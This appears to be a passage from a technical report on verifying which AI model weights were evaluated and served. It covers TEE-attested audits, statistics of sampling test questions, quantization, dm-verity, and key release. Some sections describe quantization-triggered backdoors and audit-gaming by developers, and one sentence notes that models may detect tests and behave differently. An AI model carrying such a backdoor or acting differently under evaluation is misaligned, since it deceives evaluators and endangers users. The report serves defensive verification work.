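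All these systems run fixed tests that a program can score. Many frontier evaluations instead give the model tools and internet access, or have people spend days looking for weaknesses. Those tests are hard to run entirely inside one TEE, so attesting each answer suits them better.

### What the digest of secret weights is worth to a customer

A customer who downloads an open model can hash the files to learn which digest to expect from a server. If the weights are secret, the customer has to get the expected digest from the developer. As Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* (a separate work despite its title), the customer can then confirm that something with this digest is running, but not whether it contains a backdoor or even what kind of model it is. For everything beyond the digest, the customer has to trust whoever supplied it.

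Imamura, who works at the Japanese confidential computing company Acompany, proposes that the developer supply an audit certificate along with the digest. For a language model, this would work in three steps:

1. An auditing program in a TEE hashes the secret weights, runs a benchmark and issues a certificate with the digest and the score.
2. An inference server in another TEE hashes the weights it loads and includes the digest in its own hardware attestation.
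3. The customer checks both attestations and confirms that the digests match.

The customer then knows that the served weights earned that score, without having seen them or taken the developer's word for it. Both the server and the auditing program must be open to inspection so that the customer can compute their reference values independently. If the auditing program were secret too, the customer would have to trust whoever supplied its digest. Schnabl and colleagues partly face this problem, because their test program and questions are secret. A member of the public sees only the test's digest and relies on the regulator to confirm that the test is good.

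For ordinary software, Imamura adds another certificate because the audit examines source code but the server runs the program built from it. A TEE also builds the program and certifies which source it came from. The customer can then trace the running program to its source and the source to its audit result. Model weights don't need this certificate because the audit examines them directly.

The prototype only runs a security scanner on a Python script inside an Intel TEE and produces a certificate. Nobody has yet tried the method on a language model. An audit certificate also covers only what the audit measured, so a benchmark score for resisting malicious instructions doesn't rule out a backdoor that none of the test questions triggered.

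The security of the audit depends partly on who runs the machine. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers extracted signing keys from current TEEs by tapping the memory wiring with equipment costing less than $1,000. A developer with such a key could forge a certificate with any digest and any score, and a dishonest auditor with access to the machine might steal the weights. Imamura therefore recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud company whose data centres neither side can enter. This is sensible, but it brings back some of the trust in people that the hardware was supposed to replace, and it works less well when the cloud company has invested in the developer.

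A certificate can also fail verification later, if researchers find a flaw in the TEE and the chip maker revokes the affected firmware version. Somebody then has to repeat the audit on a repaired machine, so the developer needs to keep the exact weights, and the auditor the exact test, for as long as anyone relies on the result.

### Fixing the weights before drawing the test

A technically perfect audit can still give almost no information about how the model will behave. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built models that passed audits using zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a model's score without revealing the model. The models scored over 99% accuracy in the audits but below 30% on fresh data of the same kind, even though the proofs were sound and the audited model was the one in use.

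A developer who knows the test before finishing the model can prepare training data that teach it the right answers to the test questions and different behaviour everywhere else. An insurance company, for example, could pass an accuracy audit with a model that wrongly denies most claims. Further proof that the company trained the model correctly wouldn't expose this, because the problem is in the data. Knowing part of the test was sometimes enough, and common statistical comparisons of the training and test data didn't reveal the manipulation.

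Luck and colleagues then examined nine published audit schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six were vulnerable as described. The other three didn't say when the developer would see the test, but suggested using public datasets, which a developer can study in advance. The experiments mostly used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, and the results for neural networks are preliminary. It may be harder to make a large language model behave this differently on and off a test, but a developer can still train one on the answers to a public benchmark.

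A TEE has the same weakness, since it shows only that a given test gave a given score. Schnabl and colleagues used MMLU, XSum and ToxicChat, which were already public. Public benchmarks are enough to show that the system works, but a real audit would need questions the developer hasn't seen.

The remedy follows from how a test score works as evidence. If the weights are already fixed when the auditor draws n questions at random, the score is an ordinary random sample of the model's behaviour. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, then limits how misleading it can be:

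```
chance that the measured error rate is off by more than d  ≤  2 × e^(−2 × n × d²)
```

| Questions (n) | Margin (d) | Chance of a larger error, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.7 points | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 0.0007 |
| 40,000 | 1 point | 0.0007 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. Suppose an auditor wants models that are wrong at most 5% of the time and uses 10,000 questions. The auditor allows for the 2-point margin by passing any model with a measured error rate of up to 7%, and can then be confident that the true rate is below 9%. With 500 questions, as in the Cambridge prototype, the margin is too wide for most purposes, but the formula overstates the margin when failures are rare. If 12 of 500 replies are toxic, an exact calculation gives an upper bound of about 5.5% on the true rate, with the same confidence.

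By the same inequality, a model that is right 30% of the time has less than a 1 in 10^400 chance of scoring 99% on 1,000 random questions. But if its developer has seen the questions, it can score 99% every time. The inequality no longer applies, because it assumes that the model was developed independently of the questions.

The developer must therefore commit to the weights before anyone draws the test data. In Luck and colleagues' protocol, the developer publishes a commitment, the auditor then samples the questions, and the developer proves the score last. With a TEE, the developer could publish the model's root digest in a witnessed transparency log, and the TEE would refuse to test any model with a different digest. To show that the questions were chosen later, the auditor could select them from a large secret pool using a public random number generated after the log entry.

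This order is hard to keep to because developers often test a model, fix what went wrong and test it again. Each fix changes the weights, so the developer needs a new commitment and the auditor needs new questions. In most zero-knowledge audits the developer sees the questions during the proof, so the auditor can't reuse them. Luck and colleagues suggest collecting fresh data regularly, hiding the questions with further cryptography, or auditing continuously on real users' questions. A TEE makes this easier because it hides the questions from the developer. Even so, the developer learns a little about the test from each score, and over many rounds of adjustment it could slowly tailor its model to the questions.

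The statistical guarantee covers only questions of the kind the auditor sampled. People trying to misuse a model choose their prompts deliberately and may search for the rare ones that work. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, in which case the TEE will still sign the misleading score.

### Publishing only the good results

A developer may also run many audits and show customers only the best. Imamura acknowledges that a certificate establishes what one audit found under one configuration, and does not rule out failures in other audits. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing a short test by luck. If the developer runs the test 20 times, the chance of at least one pass, with a genuine certificate for it, is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

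Imamura recommends that customers decide in advance which audit they require. This stops the developer from choosing an easy test, but not from repeating the required one. A larger test helps more. With 10,000 fresh questions per audit and the pass mark described above, a model with a true error rate over 9% has at most a 0.07% chance of passing one audit, and at most a 1.3% chance of passing at least one of 20.

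A log of every attempt would help too. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the TEE publishes its first attestation before it receives the model and publishes the score at the end. If it also published the model's digest before the test began, anyone could look for audits that started and never finished. A developer that ran the machine could still cut the power when a test was going badly, and outsiders couldn't distinguish this from a crash. The regulator could require a logged explanation for each unfinished audit or count it as a failure.

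## Converted and quantized copies of the evaluated model

An attested audit ties a score to one digest, but engineers often convert the model before release, which changes the digest. The developer then has to show that the served files came from the tested ones and, though this is harder, that the two versions behave alike.

### Why an honest conversion changes the digest

Some conversions keep every weight the same. Engineers may save the weights in a file format with a different layout, or split a model that is too large for one chip into a separate file for each chip. Both changes alter the files' digests, but anyone who has the original and converted files can check that the weights match.

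A developer could avoid this kind of mismatch by hashing the model's numbers instead of its files. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes hashing each layer of a large model separately and combining the digests in a Merkle tree. The tree's root would stay the same after a change of file format if everyone agreed on the order of the layers and on how to write each number. It wouldn't cover the tokenizer or chat template, which would need their own digests.

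Other conversions change the weights themselves. An operator can merge an adapter by adding its values to the main weights, which changes every weight the adapter affects. Quantization changes nearly all of them. In its simplest form, a program divides each weight by a fixed step size and stores the nearest whole number. Here is a model with four weights and a step of 0.1, with invented digests:

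| File | Tested version | Digest | Served version | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weights, part 1 | 0.54, −0.33 | 47ad... | 5, −3 | e210... |
| weights, part 2 | 0.16, 0.67 | d013... | 2, 7 | 7c9b... |
| configuration | 16-bit | 5e1f... | 4-bit, step 0.1 | a844... |
| whole model | | 8f2c... | | b63d... |

The server multiplies the stored numbers by 0.1 and uses the results, 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.7, as weights. No weight differs from its original value by more than 0.04, but every digest has changed.

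The order of conversions also matters. Suppose an adapter adds 0.02 to the first weight. An operator who quantizes the model and keeps the adapter separate gets 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.52. One who merges the adapter first gets 0.56, which rounds to 0.6. The two operators are serving different models, even though they started with the same files and used the same rounding rule.

### Testing the files that will be served

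The simplest remedy is to convert the model before testing it. The digests of the evaluated and served models then match, and nobody has to trust the conversion. But a developer that serves its model on several kinds of chip, or at several levels of precision, has to test every copy.

One option is to run the full evaluation on one copy and a shorter comparison on the others. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a paired audit of this kind for adapters. The operator runs the same inputs before and after quantization, checks both sets of answers against the correct ones, and flags any group of inputs with too many new errors. They repeat the audit whenever the quantization settings change.

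A paired test on harmful requests would count the requests that the original model refuses but the converted copy answers. If there are none among 1,000 randomly chosen requests, the true rate for requests of that kind is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

The developer of an open model can't test every copy, because other people make most of them. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) counts over 70,000 models on Hugging Face in k-quants, a single family of quantized formats. Testing a copy therefore falls to whoever decides to serve it.

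### Repeating the conversion

If the testers used the original files, a second party can convert those files again and compare the digest of the result with the digest of the served files. This works only if the conversion is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives exactly the same output.

Simple rounding with a fixed step is easy to repeat. K-quants are harder to repeat, because the program searches for step sizes that suit each block of weights. GPTQ, another common method, also uses sample texts (calibration data) to decide how to round, so the second party needs the same texts, settings and version of the program.

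Even with all of these, the digests may differ. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and GPUs don't always add in the same order. Suppose one run divides a weight by its step size and gets 2.4999, and another gets 2.5001. The first stores 2 and the second stores 3, so the files have different digests although nobody tampered with them. A program that writes the date into the file causes the same problem.

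A developer can avoid most of this by fixing the order of the arithmetic, specifying the processor type and leaving out dates. The conversion may run more slowly, but this hardly matters for a job done once per release. It would be wise to test the procedure on two machines before promising outsiders that they can repeat it.

Anyone can repeat the conversion of an open model. For a closed model, a second party needs access to the original weights to do this, perhaps as an assessor working inside the developer's offices. Outsiders then have to trust that assessor, but not the developer or a chip maker.

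### Converting inside a TEE

A TEE can perform the conversion when the developer won't show the weights to anyone. Schnabl and colleagues include a protocol for this, called PREPARE, in their design for attested audits. The TEE starts up and receives the encrypted model in the same way as for an audit. The conversion then takes three steps:

1. The TEE decrypts the model, quantizes it and hashes both versions.
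2. The chip signs a hardware attestation containing both digests.
3. The TEE returns the quantized model to the developer in encrypted form, publishes the attestation and shuts down.

Anyone can then confirm that the model with digest B came from the model with digest A, without seeing either model. The conversion doesn't have to be repeatable, because the attestation describes a single run. The signed data contain only the two digests, so readers can know the conversion method and settings only if the software image fixes them.

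The published pseudocode encrypts the quantized model with the wrong key, a mistake that an implementer would need to fix. The TEE should use the secret key it shares with the developer, as the text describes. The pseudocode uses the encapsulated form of that key, which the developer has already sent over the network, so an eavesdropper could decrypt the weights if the pseudocode were implemented as written.

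Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the preparation step could also include fine-tuning. The attestation would still correctly show where the new model came from, but fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour completely, so the attestation doesn't justify applying the original model's test results to the new one.

### Whether one copy's results apply to the other

Schnabl and colleagues nevertheless want to use PREPARE to let developers audit a quantized copy, because some TEEs have too little memory for a full model. The developer would serve the full model and use the attestation to convince others that the audit is "a valid approximation". Companies often do the opposite, testing the full model and serving users a quantized copy.

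Schnabl and colleagues compared copies of Llama-3.1-8B at 2, 4 and 8 bits per weight to see how much quantization matters. Counting only valid answers, the 4-bit copy scored 56.2% on the multiple-choice test MMLU and the 8-bit copy 57.5%. On 500 prompts each, the three copies gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that even aggressive quantization may have minimal effect on toxicity, but a test with so few prompts could easily have missed a rise in toxic replies from 2% to 4%.

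Larger comparisons have found mixed results. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) found that quantization generally makes models less safe, although 8-bit formats often matched the original. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes made models less likely to refuse and sometimes more likely. According to *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (2025), the effect depends on the model's size, the quantization software, the number of bits and how trustworthiness is measured.

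The type of test may also matter. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) cites earlier research that found severe losses of safety when models wrote free-form answers. A multiple-choice test such as MMLU could miss such losses, because the model only has to pick a letter.

Test results for a full model or its quantized copy can be misleading about the other. Quantization often makes a model slightly less capable, so testing the quantized copy may understate how much the full model could help with a cyberattack. Testing the full model may overstate how reliably the quantized copy refuses to help. If the developer is honest, these differences are often small and a short comparison can measure them, but a dishonest developer can make them very large.

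### Models that turn harmful when quantized

In the four-weight example, any first weight between 0.45 and 0.55 is stored as 5, so many different full models produce the same quantized copy. An attacker can train a harmful model, work out how far each weight can move without changing the copy, and retrain the full model within those limits to behave well. Testers who examine the full model see good behaviour, but the harmful behaviour returns when somebody quantizes it.

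*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) introduced this attack on language models. The quantized models wrote insecure code, inserted content the attacker had chosen into answers, or refused ordinary requests. The attack worked on simple rounding methods, and the 2025 follow-up extended it to k-quants, which are more complex and more popular.

More variants followed in 2026. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, made the harmful behaviour more frequent. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, attacked translation models, and *AGENTQ* (2026) extended the attack to AI agents. Li and colleagues left the main model alone and put the attack in an adapter. The table gives some of the results:

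| Source | Model | Behaviour | Full precision | Quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | writes code with security flaws | 0.1% | 80.0% |
| Egashira and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | mentions McDonald's | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Egashira and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | complies with harmful requests | 8.0% | 93.7% |
| Song and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | complies with harmful requests | 2.5% | 93.9–96.2% |
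| Song and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | refuses harmless requests | 0% | 62.7–72.7% |
| Dardini and colleagues | M2M100 1.2B | swaps friend and enemy in translations | 0% | 83.3–85.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B with adapter | labels unsafe content as safe | 7.3% | 47.7–94.0% |

An honest version of the adapter in the last row made the same error in 6.7% to 10% of cases, with or without quantization.

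A good score at full precision does not show that a quantized copy is safe. Before the attack, Llama 3.1 8B wrote code without detected flaws 71.5% of the time. The attacked version did so 99.9% of the time at full precision, so a buyer comparing the two would probably have chosen the dangerous one.

Proof of an honest conversion doesn't help either, because the attacker doesn't need to interfere with the quantization. A second party who repeated the conversion would get the same harmful copy with the same digest, and a PREPARE attestation would correctly link it to the full model that passed the tests. At a closed developer, the attacker could be an insider who controls the last stage of training and knows which format the company will serve.

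Testing the served files is more effective. Dardini and colleagues conclude that tests on the exact quantized files would have exposed the behaviour in all their experiments, provided the tests covered it. A general check of translation quality might miss a swap between "friend" and "enemy".

Testing one quantized copy also does not show that another is safe. Dardini and colleagues prepared one M2M100 model for an 8-bit format, where it swapped "friend" and "enemy" 86.4% of the time. In a 4-bit format called NF4, the rate was only 5.5%. Li and colleagues found that results can also depend on how the operator installs an adapter. One of their adapters made a model call the wrong software function in 92.8% of targeted cases under a 4-bit method called AWQ. When they merged the adapter before quantizing, the rate fell to 1.6%. Under simple rounding, the rate stayed near 98% with or without merging.

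These experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. Dardini and colleagues ran each experiment only once, used synthetic translation data, and did not determine whether the attack works as well on much larger models. Their attack also lowered translation quality by 5 to 6 points on a standard 100-point scale, which a careful buyer might notice.

Some defences repair the quantized model without knowing what the attack does. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compares the output of each part of the model before and after quantization on harmless prompts, then adds a small correction where the outputs differ most. Against a recent attack that uses a few unusually large weights to distort the rounding of others, the full correction reduced the average attack success rate from 68.2% to 0.3%. A smaller correction that needs less memory reduced it to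 6.9%. The correction adds weights, so the corrected model has a new digest and needs its own evaluation.

### Signing the rounding error

Sharif's draft tries to make quantization checkable by having whoever performs it sign a record. The record contains the digests of the full and quantized models, the method, the name and digest of the conversion program, and each layer's largest rounding error and mean squared error. Under the draft, verifiers should reject a model whose errors exceed a limit for that method, because unusually large errors may indicate tampering. Implementers choose the limits. The draft was one person's proposal, and its March 2026 version expired on 2 October.

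Error limits would catch a crude substitution, and perhaps the attack with unusually large weights, but they are a poor defence against the attack Sharif cites to justify them. Egashira and colleagues' basic method moves the full model's weights towards their rounded values, so the errors tend to shrink. With Li and colleagues' adapter, the main model is clean, so its quantization record would be the same with or without the attack.

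The draft also gives the attack a "success rate" of 88.7%. This figure appears to come from *Mind the Gap*, where it is the percentage-point drop in how often one attacked model wrote secure code, from 100% at full precision to 11.3% after quantization.

Small errors don't guarantee similar behaviour, because a model adds up many weighted inputs and the errors can add up too. Suppose the four-weight model multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and refuses the request if the total is negative:

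| Inputs | Total before rounding | Total after rounding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, −1 | −0.30 | −0.30 | refuses both times |
| −1, 1, 1, 1 | −0.04 | +0.10 | refuses, then complies |

The average weight error is 0.035 in both rows. The errors cancel out with the first set of inputs, but with the second they all increase the total.

In a real model the effect can be much larger. If a layer adds up 4,096 weighted inputs of size 1 and every weight has an error of 0.0012, errors with random signs typically change the total by about 0.08. An input chosen so that all the errors add together changes it by 4.9, or 64 times as much. A verifier could calculate the largest possible change for the whole model, but over dozens of layers it would usually be too large to rule anything out.

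Seo and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the size of the weight error is a poor guide to harmful behaviour. They made one small correction in each part of the model. The attacks still succeeded 30% of the time on average when the correction targeted the largest pattern in the weight errors, but stopped working when it targeted the largest pattern in the output differences.

The draft's sample record lists a largest error of 0.0012 and a mean squared error of 0.00003 for the same layer, which is impossible. If the largest error is 0.0012, no squared error can exceed 0.00000144, but the listed mean is about 21 times that. A verifier that only compared each figure with a generous limit would accept the record.

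The digests of the two models and the conversion program are more useful than the error figures. If the record also included the settings and the digest of any calibration data, a second party could try to repeat the conversion. The evaluator could then sign a separate claim that contains the digests of both models and the results of a paired test.

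## Proving which weights an inference server loaded

Customers can't read a server's disk to check whether the developer is serving the copy of the model that the evaluators tested. They can ask for hardware attestation, but the usual report covers only the software that the machine started with, so a customer with a genuine report may still not know which model is running.

### Who supplies the evidence and who checks it

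Birkholz and colleagues define a role for each party to an attestation. In an AI service, the roles would usually fall like this:

| Role | Task | In an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| attester | produces the signed evidence | the inference server |
| endorser | vouches for the chip's signing key | AMD, Intel or NVIDIA |
| reference value provider | supplies the expected digests | the developer or hosting company |
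| verifier | checks the evidence | a program on the customer's computer, or an outside service |
| relying party | acts on the result | the customer |

AMD, the endorser, can confirm that a genuine AMD processor signed a measurement, but not which program the measurement belongs to. The hosting company, the reference value provider, knows the program but may have a reason to misstate it. A careful customer will therefore want to compute the expected digest from published source code, which works only if the same source always produces the same file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide to running AI models in TEEs, points out that if one party builds the software alone, the others can't be sure that party added nothing to it.

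To get a report, the verifier first sends a nonce. In simplified form, following *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, the chip returns:

```
report = Sign(chip's private key; digest of the code, nonce)
```

Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two ways of organising the verifier's checks. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, uses both for Model Vault Encrypted, its service for running models in TEEs. On AMD processors, a program on the customer's side sends the nonce and checks the evidence itself, which Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model. On Intel processors, Cohere uses the passport model, in which the server sends its evidence to Intel's verification service and gets back a signed token, valid for a few minutes, to show to customers. This saves customers some work, but they also have to trust Intel's service. Intel can supply further attestations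 as evidence that the service ran unmodified code.

### What the CPU and GPU measure

AI companies that use TEEs often run the model in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts. AMD calls its version of this technology SEV-SNP, and Intel calls its version TDX. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its initial memory to get the launch measurement. Imamura describes several other places where a verifier can find digests:

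| Record | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| launch measurement | MEASUREMENT | MRTD | the processor, at launch |
| configuration field | HOST_DATA | MR_CONFIG_ID | the host, at launch |
| runtime registers | PCRs in a virtual security chip | RTMRs | software in the virtual machine, at any time |
| free data | REPORT_DATA | REPORT_DATA | software in the virtual machine, when it requests a report |

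A dishonest host could put any digest in the configuration field, but the verifier would see it. Some systems use this field for the digest of a policy that lists the permitted programs. The host passes the policy itself to the virtual machine, which hashes it and refuses to continue if the result doesn't match the field.

Software can add to a runtime register but can't overwrite it. Each new entry changes the register's value by this rule:

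```
new value = H(old value, new digest)
```

Suppose a server records the digest of its inference program, p, and then the digest of its weights, w. Starting from zero, the register goes to H(0, p) and then to H(H(0, p), w). If the server later loads other weights and records them, the value changes, and nobody can get the earlier value back without restarting the machine. The server also keeps an ordinary log of the entries. The verifier recomputes the register's value from the log, and if anyone has edited the log, the result won't match the register.

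The server keeps the weights in the GPU's memory while it answers questions, so the verifier also needs evidence about the GPU. Birkholz and colleagues call a machine like this a composite device, in which each part produces its own evidence and a lead attester collects it. According to Cohere, the GPU's evidence covers its firmware and driver and confirms that debugging is off and confidential mode is on. If debugging were on, an operator might see or change what the GPU was doing.

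Cohere has NVIDIA's online service compare the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. Tinfoil has the virtual machine check each GPU during startup and stop if the check fails. Tinfoil's customers then need to check only the CPU's report, because its measurement covers the program that checked the GPUs. The GPU's evidence doesn't include a digest of the weights in either case, so the digest has to come from the CPU side.

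### Why a launch measurement misses the weights

Suppose an operator starts the approved virtual machine with the approved inference program and obtains a report with the correct launch measurement. The operator then attaches a disk that holds a cheaper model. The inference program loads whatever model is on the disk, and every later report still shows the correct launch measurement.

The operator could instead build the weights into the virtual machine's image, so that the attestation covers them from the start. Tinfoil considered this but preferred to maintain one image for all its models and add the weights separately.

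In Imamura's design, the inference server hashes the weights as it loads them and writes the digest to the free data field or to a runtime register. The chip doesn't check the digest, but customers can rely on it because the launch measurement and the file log show which server program computed it, and customers can read that program's source code.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a research prototype that includes a digest of the weights in its attestations. The prototype runs AI agents on an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, so that regulators can check what an agent did without seeing the model. The attestations added less than 1% to the running time.

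Larger models take longer to hash. At the speed Chantasantitam and colleagues measured in their attested evaluations, hashing Kimi K2 would take nearly 17 minutes each time a server started. Hashing several parts of the model at once would shorten this.

The server also has to hash the same bytes it will use. If it reads the file once to hash it and again to load it, an operator who controls the disk can supply the approved weights the first time and different ones the second. A safe program copies each piece of the file into protected memory, hashes it there and sends that copy to the GPU.

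### Checking every disk read with Modelwrap

Tinfoil's open-source program Modelwrap makes the machine refuse the wrong weights instead of only reporting them. It relies on dm-verity, a part of the Linux kernel that Android phones have used since 2013 to detect changes to their system files. Tinfoil prepares and starts a server as follows:

1. Modelwrap downloads a specific version of a model from Hugging Face, checks the files against the hub's checksums and packs them into a read-only disk image.
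2. It divides the image into 4 KB blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them.
3. Tinfoil writes the root of the tree in a configuration file and puts the digest of that file on the kernel command line, the settings that the operating system receives at startup. The launch measurement covers this line.
4. During startup, the virtual machine checks that the configuration file has the right digest, then gives the root to dm-verity.
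5. Whenever the inference program reads a block, dm-verity hashes it and checks it against the tree. If the block doesn't match, the program gets an error instead of the data.

The attestation still records only how the machine started, but it now shows that the machine started with a particular root and with software that will read only data that matches that root from the model disk. Tinfoil can use a standard inference program without changing it.

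The tree is small compared with the model. A 140 GB image contains about 34.2 million blocks of 4,096 bytes. Each SHA-256 digest takes 32 bytes, so 128 digests fit in one block. The kernel groups the digests into blocks and hashes those blocks in turn, until only one block is left:

| Level | Blocks of digests | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 267,029 | 1.09 GB |
| 2 | 2,087 | 8.5 MB |
| 3 | 17 | 70 KB |
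| 4 | 1 | 4 KB |

The digest of the last block is the root. The four levels take 1.10 GB in total, or 0.79% of the image, which agrees with the 0.8% that Tinfoil measured. A binary tree would need 26 levels. Four levels are enough for models of up to about 1.1 TB, so Kimi K2 also needs four, like the 140 GB model.

How far an operator gets depends on how many of the pieces they replace:

| What the operator replaces | What happens |
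|---|---|
| one block of the weights | dm-verity refuses to read the block |
| the whole disk, including the tree | the tree doesn't lead to the expected root, and reads fail |
| the disk and the root in the configuration file | the virtual machine detects the wrong configuration and stops |
| the disk, the configuration file and the command line | the launch measurement changes, and the customer's program refuses to connect |
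| all of these and the published reference value | the customer's program accepts the new model |

The swap in the last row requires the ability to publish reference values in Tinfoil's name, which an administrator may have. Tinfoil publishes each release's expected measurements in Sigstore's public log, so the swap would at least leave a record.

The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page describes an option that logs damaged blocks but still lets programs read them. Another option checks each block only the first time a program reads it, which saves work but misses any later change to that block. Someone inspecting a server's published software should confirm that both options are off.

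Tinfoil's own benchmarks are the only published figures for Modelwrap's speed. Building the image, which the operator does once per model version, took 4 minutes 5 seconds for the 183 GB model GPT-OSS-120B and 13 minutes 25 seconds for Kimi K2. Reading the files from a fast disk for the first time took about 80% longer with the checks. A disk that reads 5 GB a second without the checks would take 66 seconds to load 183 GB instead of 37. Tinfoil expects newer Linux versions to reduce this slowdown. The checks don't slow inference, because the server no longer reads from the disk once the weights are in GPU memory.

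The Modelwrap root differs from the root digest in an OMS signature, even for identical files, because it covers a disk image, while the OMS digest covers a list of file digests. The Modelwrap root also depends on a salt, a value that dm-verity adds to each block before hashing it. For an open model, anyone can run Modelwrap on the public files and compare the result with the root in Tinfoil's configuration. For a closed model, the evaluator would have to record both numbers, or someone with access to the files would have to sign a claim linking them.

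### Connecting the customer to the attested machine

A dishonest operator could run one approved server and use its attestation reports to reassure customers while a different server answers their questions. To prevent this, the approved server creates an encryption key pair in protected memory and includes the public key in its attestation. The customer's program encrypts each question with that key, so only the attested server can read it. Cohere and Tinfoil do this. An answer returned over the encrypted connection must then have come from the attested server or from another machine that the server contacted.

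At Tinfoil, the customer's program connects to a router that runs in its own TEE. The router checks the attestation of each model server before sending it any questions, and checks again periodically. The customer therefore verifies the router and relies on the router's published code to verify the model servers. Each response names the server that produced it.

The router has a fixed list of each model's public code repository, and changing the list changes the router's measurement. But the router compares each model server with the latest release in the repository. If Tinfoil published a new release with different weights, the router would accept servers running it, and so would a customer who relied on the standard check. To confirm that the served model is the one evaluated, a customer has to look up the release that the router reports and compare its weight root with the one in the evaluation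 record.

A customer who uploads a private model to Tinfoil can build the disk image and publish the root without publishing the weights. The customer's users can then confirm that they get the same model every time.

### Releasing the decryption key only to approved machines

Attestation can protect developers from the operator as well as customers. If a developer sends its weights to somebody else's data centre, the operator might steal or alter them. To prevent this, the developer can encrypt the weights and release the key only to a machine with an acceptable attestation. Birkholz and colleagues list this use of attestation and give the example of a manufacturer protecting a model inside devices that it sells.

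Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the exchange for an AI server:

1. The operator copies the encrypted weights to the server.
2. The TEE creates a temporary key pair and obtains an attestation that includes the public key.
3. A key management service checks the attestation, encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
4. The TEE decrypts the weights' key, and then the weights.

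Someone who intercepts the reply can't use it, because the temporary private key never leaves the TEE.

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* follows the same plan in a reference design for confidential virtual machines with GPUs. The model provider supplies the encrypted weights and the virtual machine image, and the operator supplies only the hardware. The attestation must cover every component that can read the weights or the users' questions. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* adds that a change to the kernel, drivers, inference server or relevant settings changes the measurements, so someone has to approve the new measurements before the updated machine can obtain the production keys. The image also has no remote login for administrators, which removes an easy way to alter the running software.

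Releasing a key doesn't by itself show which weights a server loaded. NVIDIA's design lets the server fetch the encrypted weights after it has started. When it does, the measurements of the startup software don't identify the weights. If a developer encrypts versions 7 and 8 with the same key, a server approved for version 8 can also decrypt version 7, and the operator chooses which file to supply. The developer can prevent this by using a separate key for each version or by having the server check the weights' digest before using them.

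With one of these additions, key release is a stronger safeguard than attestation alone. Customers may forget to check an attestation, but a server can't run an encrypted model without its key. A developer could have the key service release a model's key only if an evaluator has signed a record naming the model's digest, so that no server in the fleet could run a model without such a record.

The key service itself then needs protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run it:

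- **The developer's account with the cloud provider.** This is the easiest choice. But an attacker who takes over an administrator's account can edit the release policy and decrypt the weights, and the cloud provider itself may have access.
- **A machine that the developer owns.** This takes the cloud provider out of the picture, but the developer has to build a secure service that checks attestations correctly.
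- **Inside the TEE that runs the model.** The key then never leaves protected hardware. This is difficult to build, because some TEEs have no permanent storage in which to keep a key.

Wherever the service runs, the developer has to remove the measurements of old server software from the approved list. Otherwise an attacker can start a version with a known flaw, get the key legitimately and use the flaw to steal the weights. The guide also suggests keeping the service for an especially dangerous model offline except when a server needs to load the model.

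### The Weight Custody Manifest

Developers and operators have no common format for agreeing on such conditions. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on one attempt at a format, the Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September. This file identifies the weights and lists the server software allowed to decrypt them. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. The manifest can also link to an OMS signature, which ties it to the signed model.

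To get the model's key, a server first requests a single-use challenge. Its attestation must include that challenge, the measurement of its software and a temporary public key, plus GPU evidence if the manifest requires it. The key service checks the signatures, the certificates and their revocation status. It then encrypts the key so that only that server can decrypt it.

Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, ran the public demonstration for the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The program made a manifest with a list of approved measurements, then sent two requests to the key service. The service released the key for the first request, which contained an approved measurement, but refused the second because it contained the measurement of a modified server, which wasn't on the list.

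Both requests used artificial evidence, and the key was a placeholder. The demonstration runs in a single ordinary Python process, without a TEE or a model. The standard's 91 public tests all pass, but they also use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. They test whether the program makes the right decision when it receives certain data, not whether the data could only have come from a protected machine. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers hosted by Google and Microsoft. A developer would need to repeat that test on the machines it planned to use.

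The standard also requires the server to renew its permission at regular intervals after the key is released. If the server fails to renew, it must stop answering questions and erase the key. This limits how long a withdrawn model can stay in service, but only if the server's software follows these rules. Siddique acknowledges that marking a key as erased in a Python program doesn't prove that the key has gone from memory.

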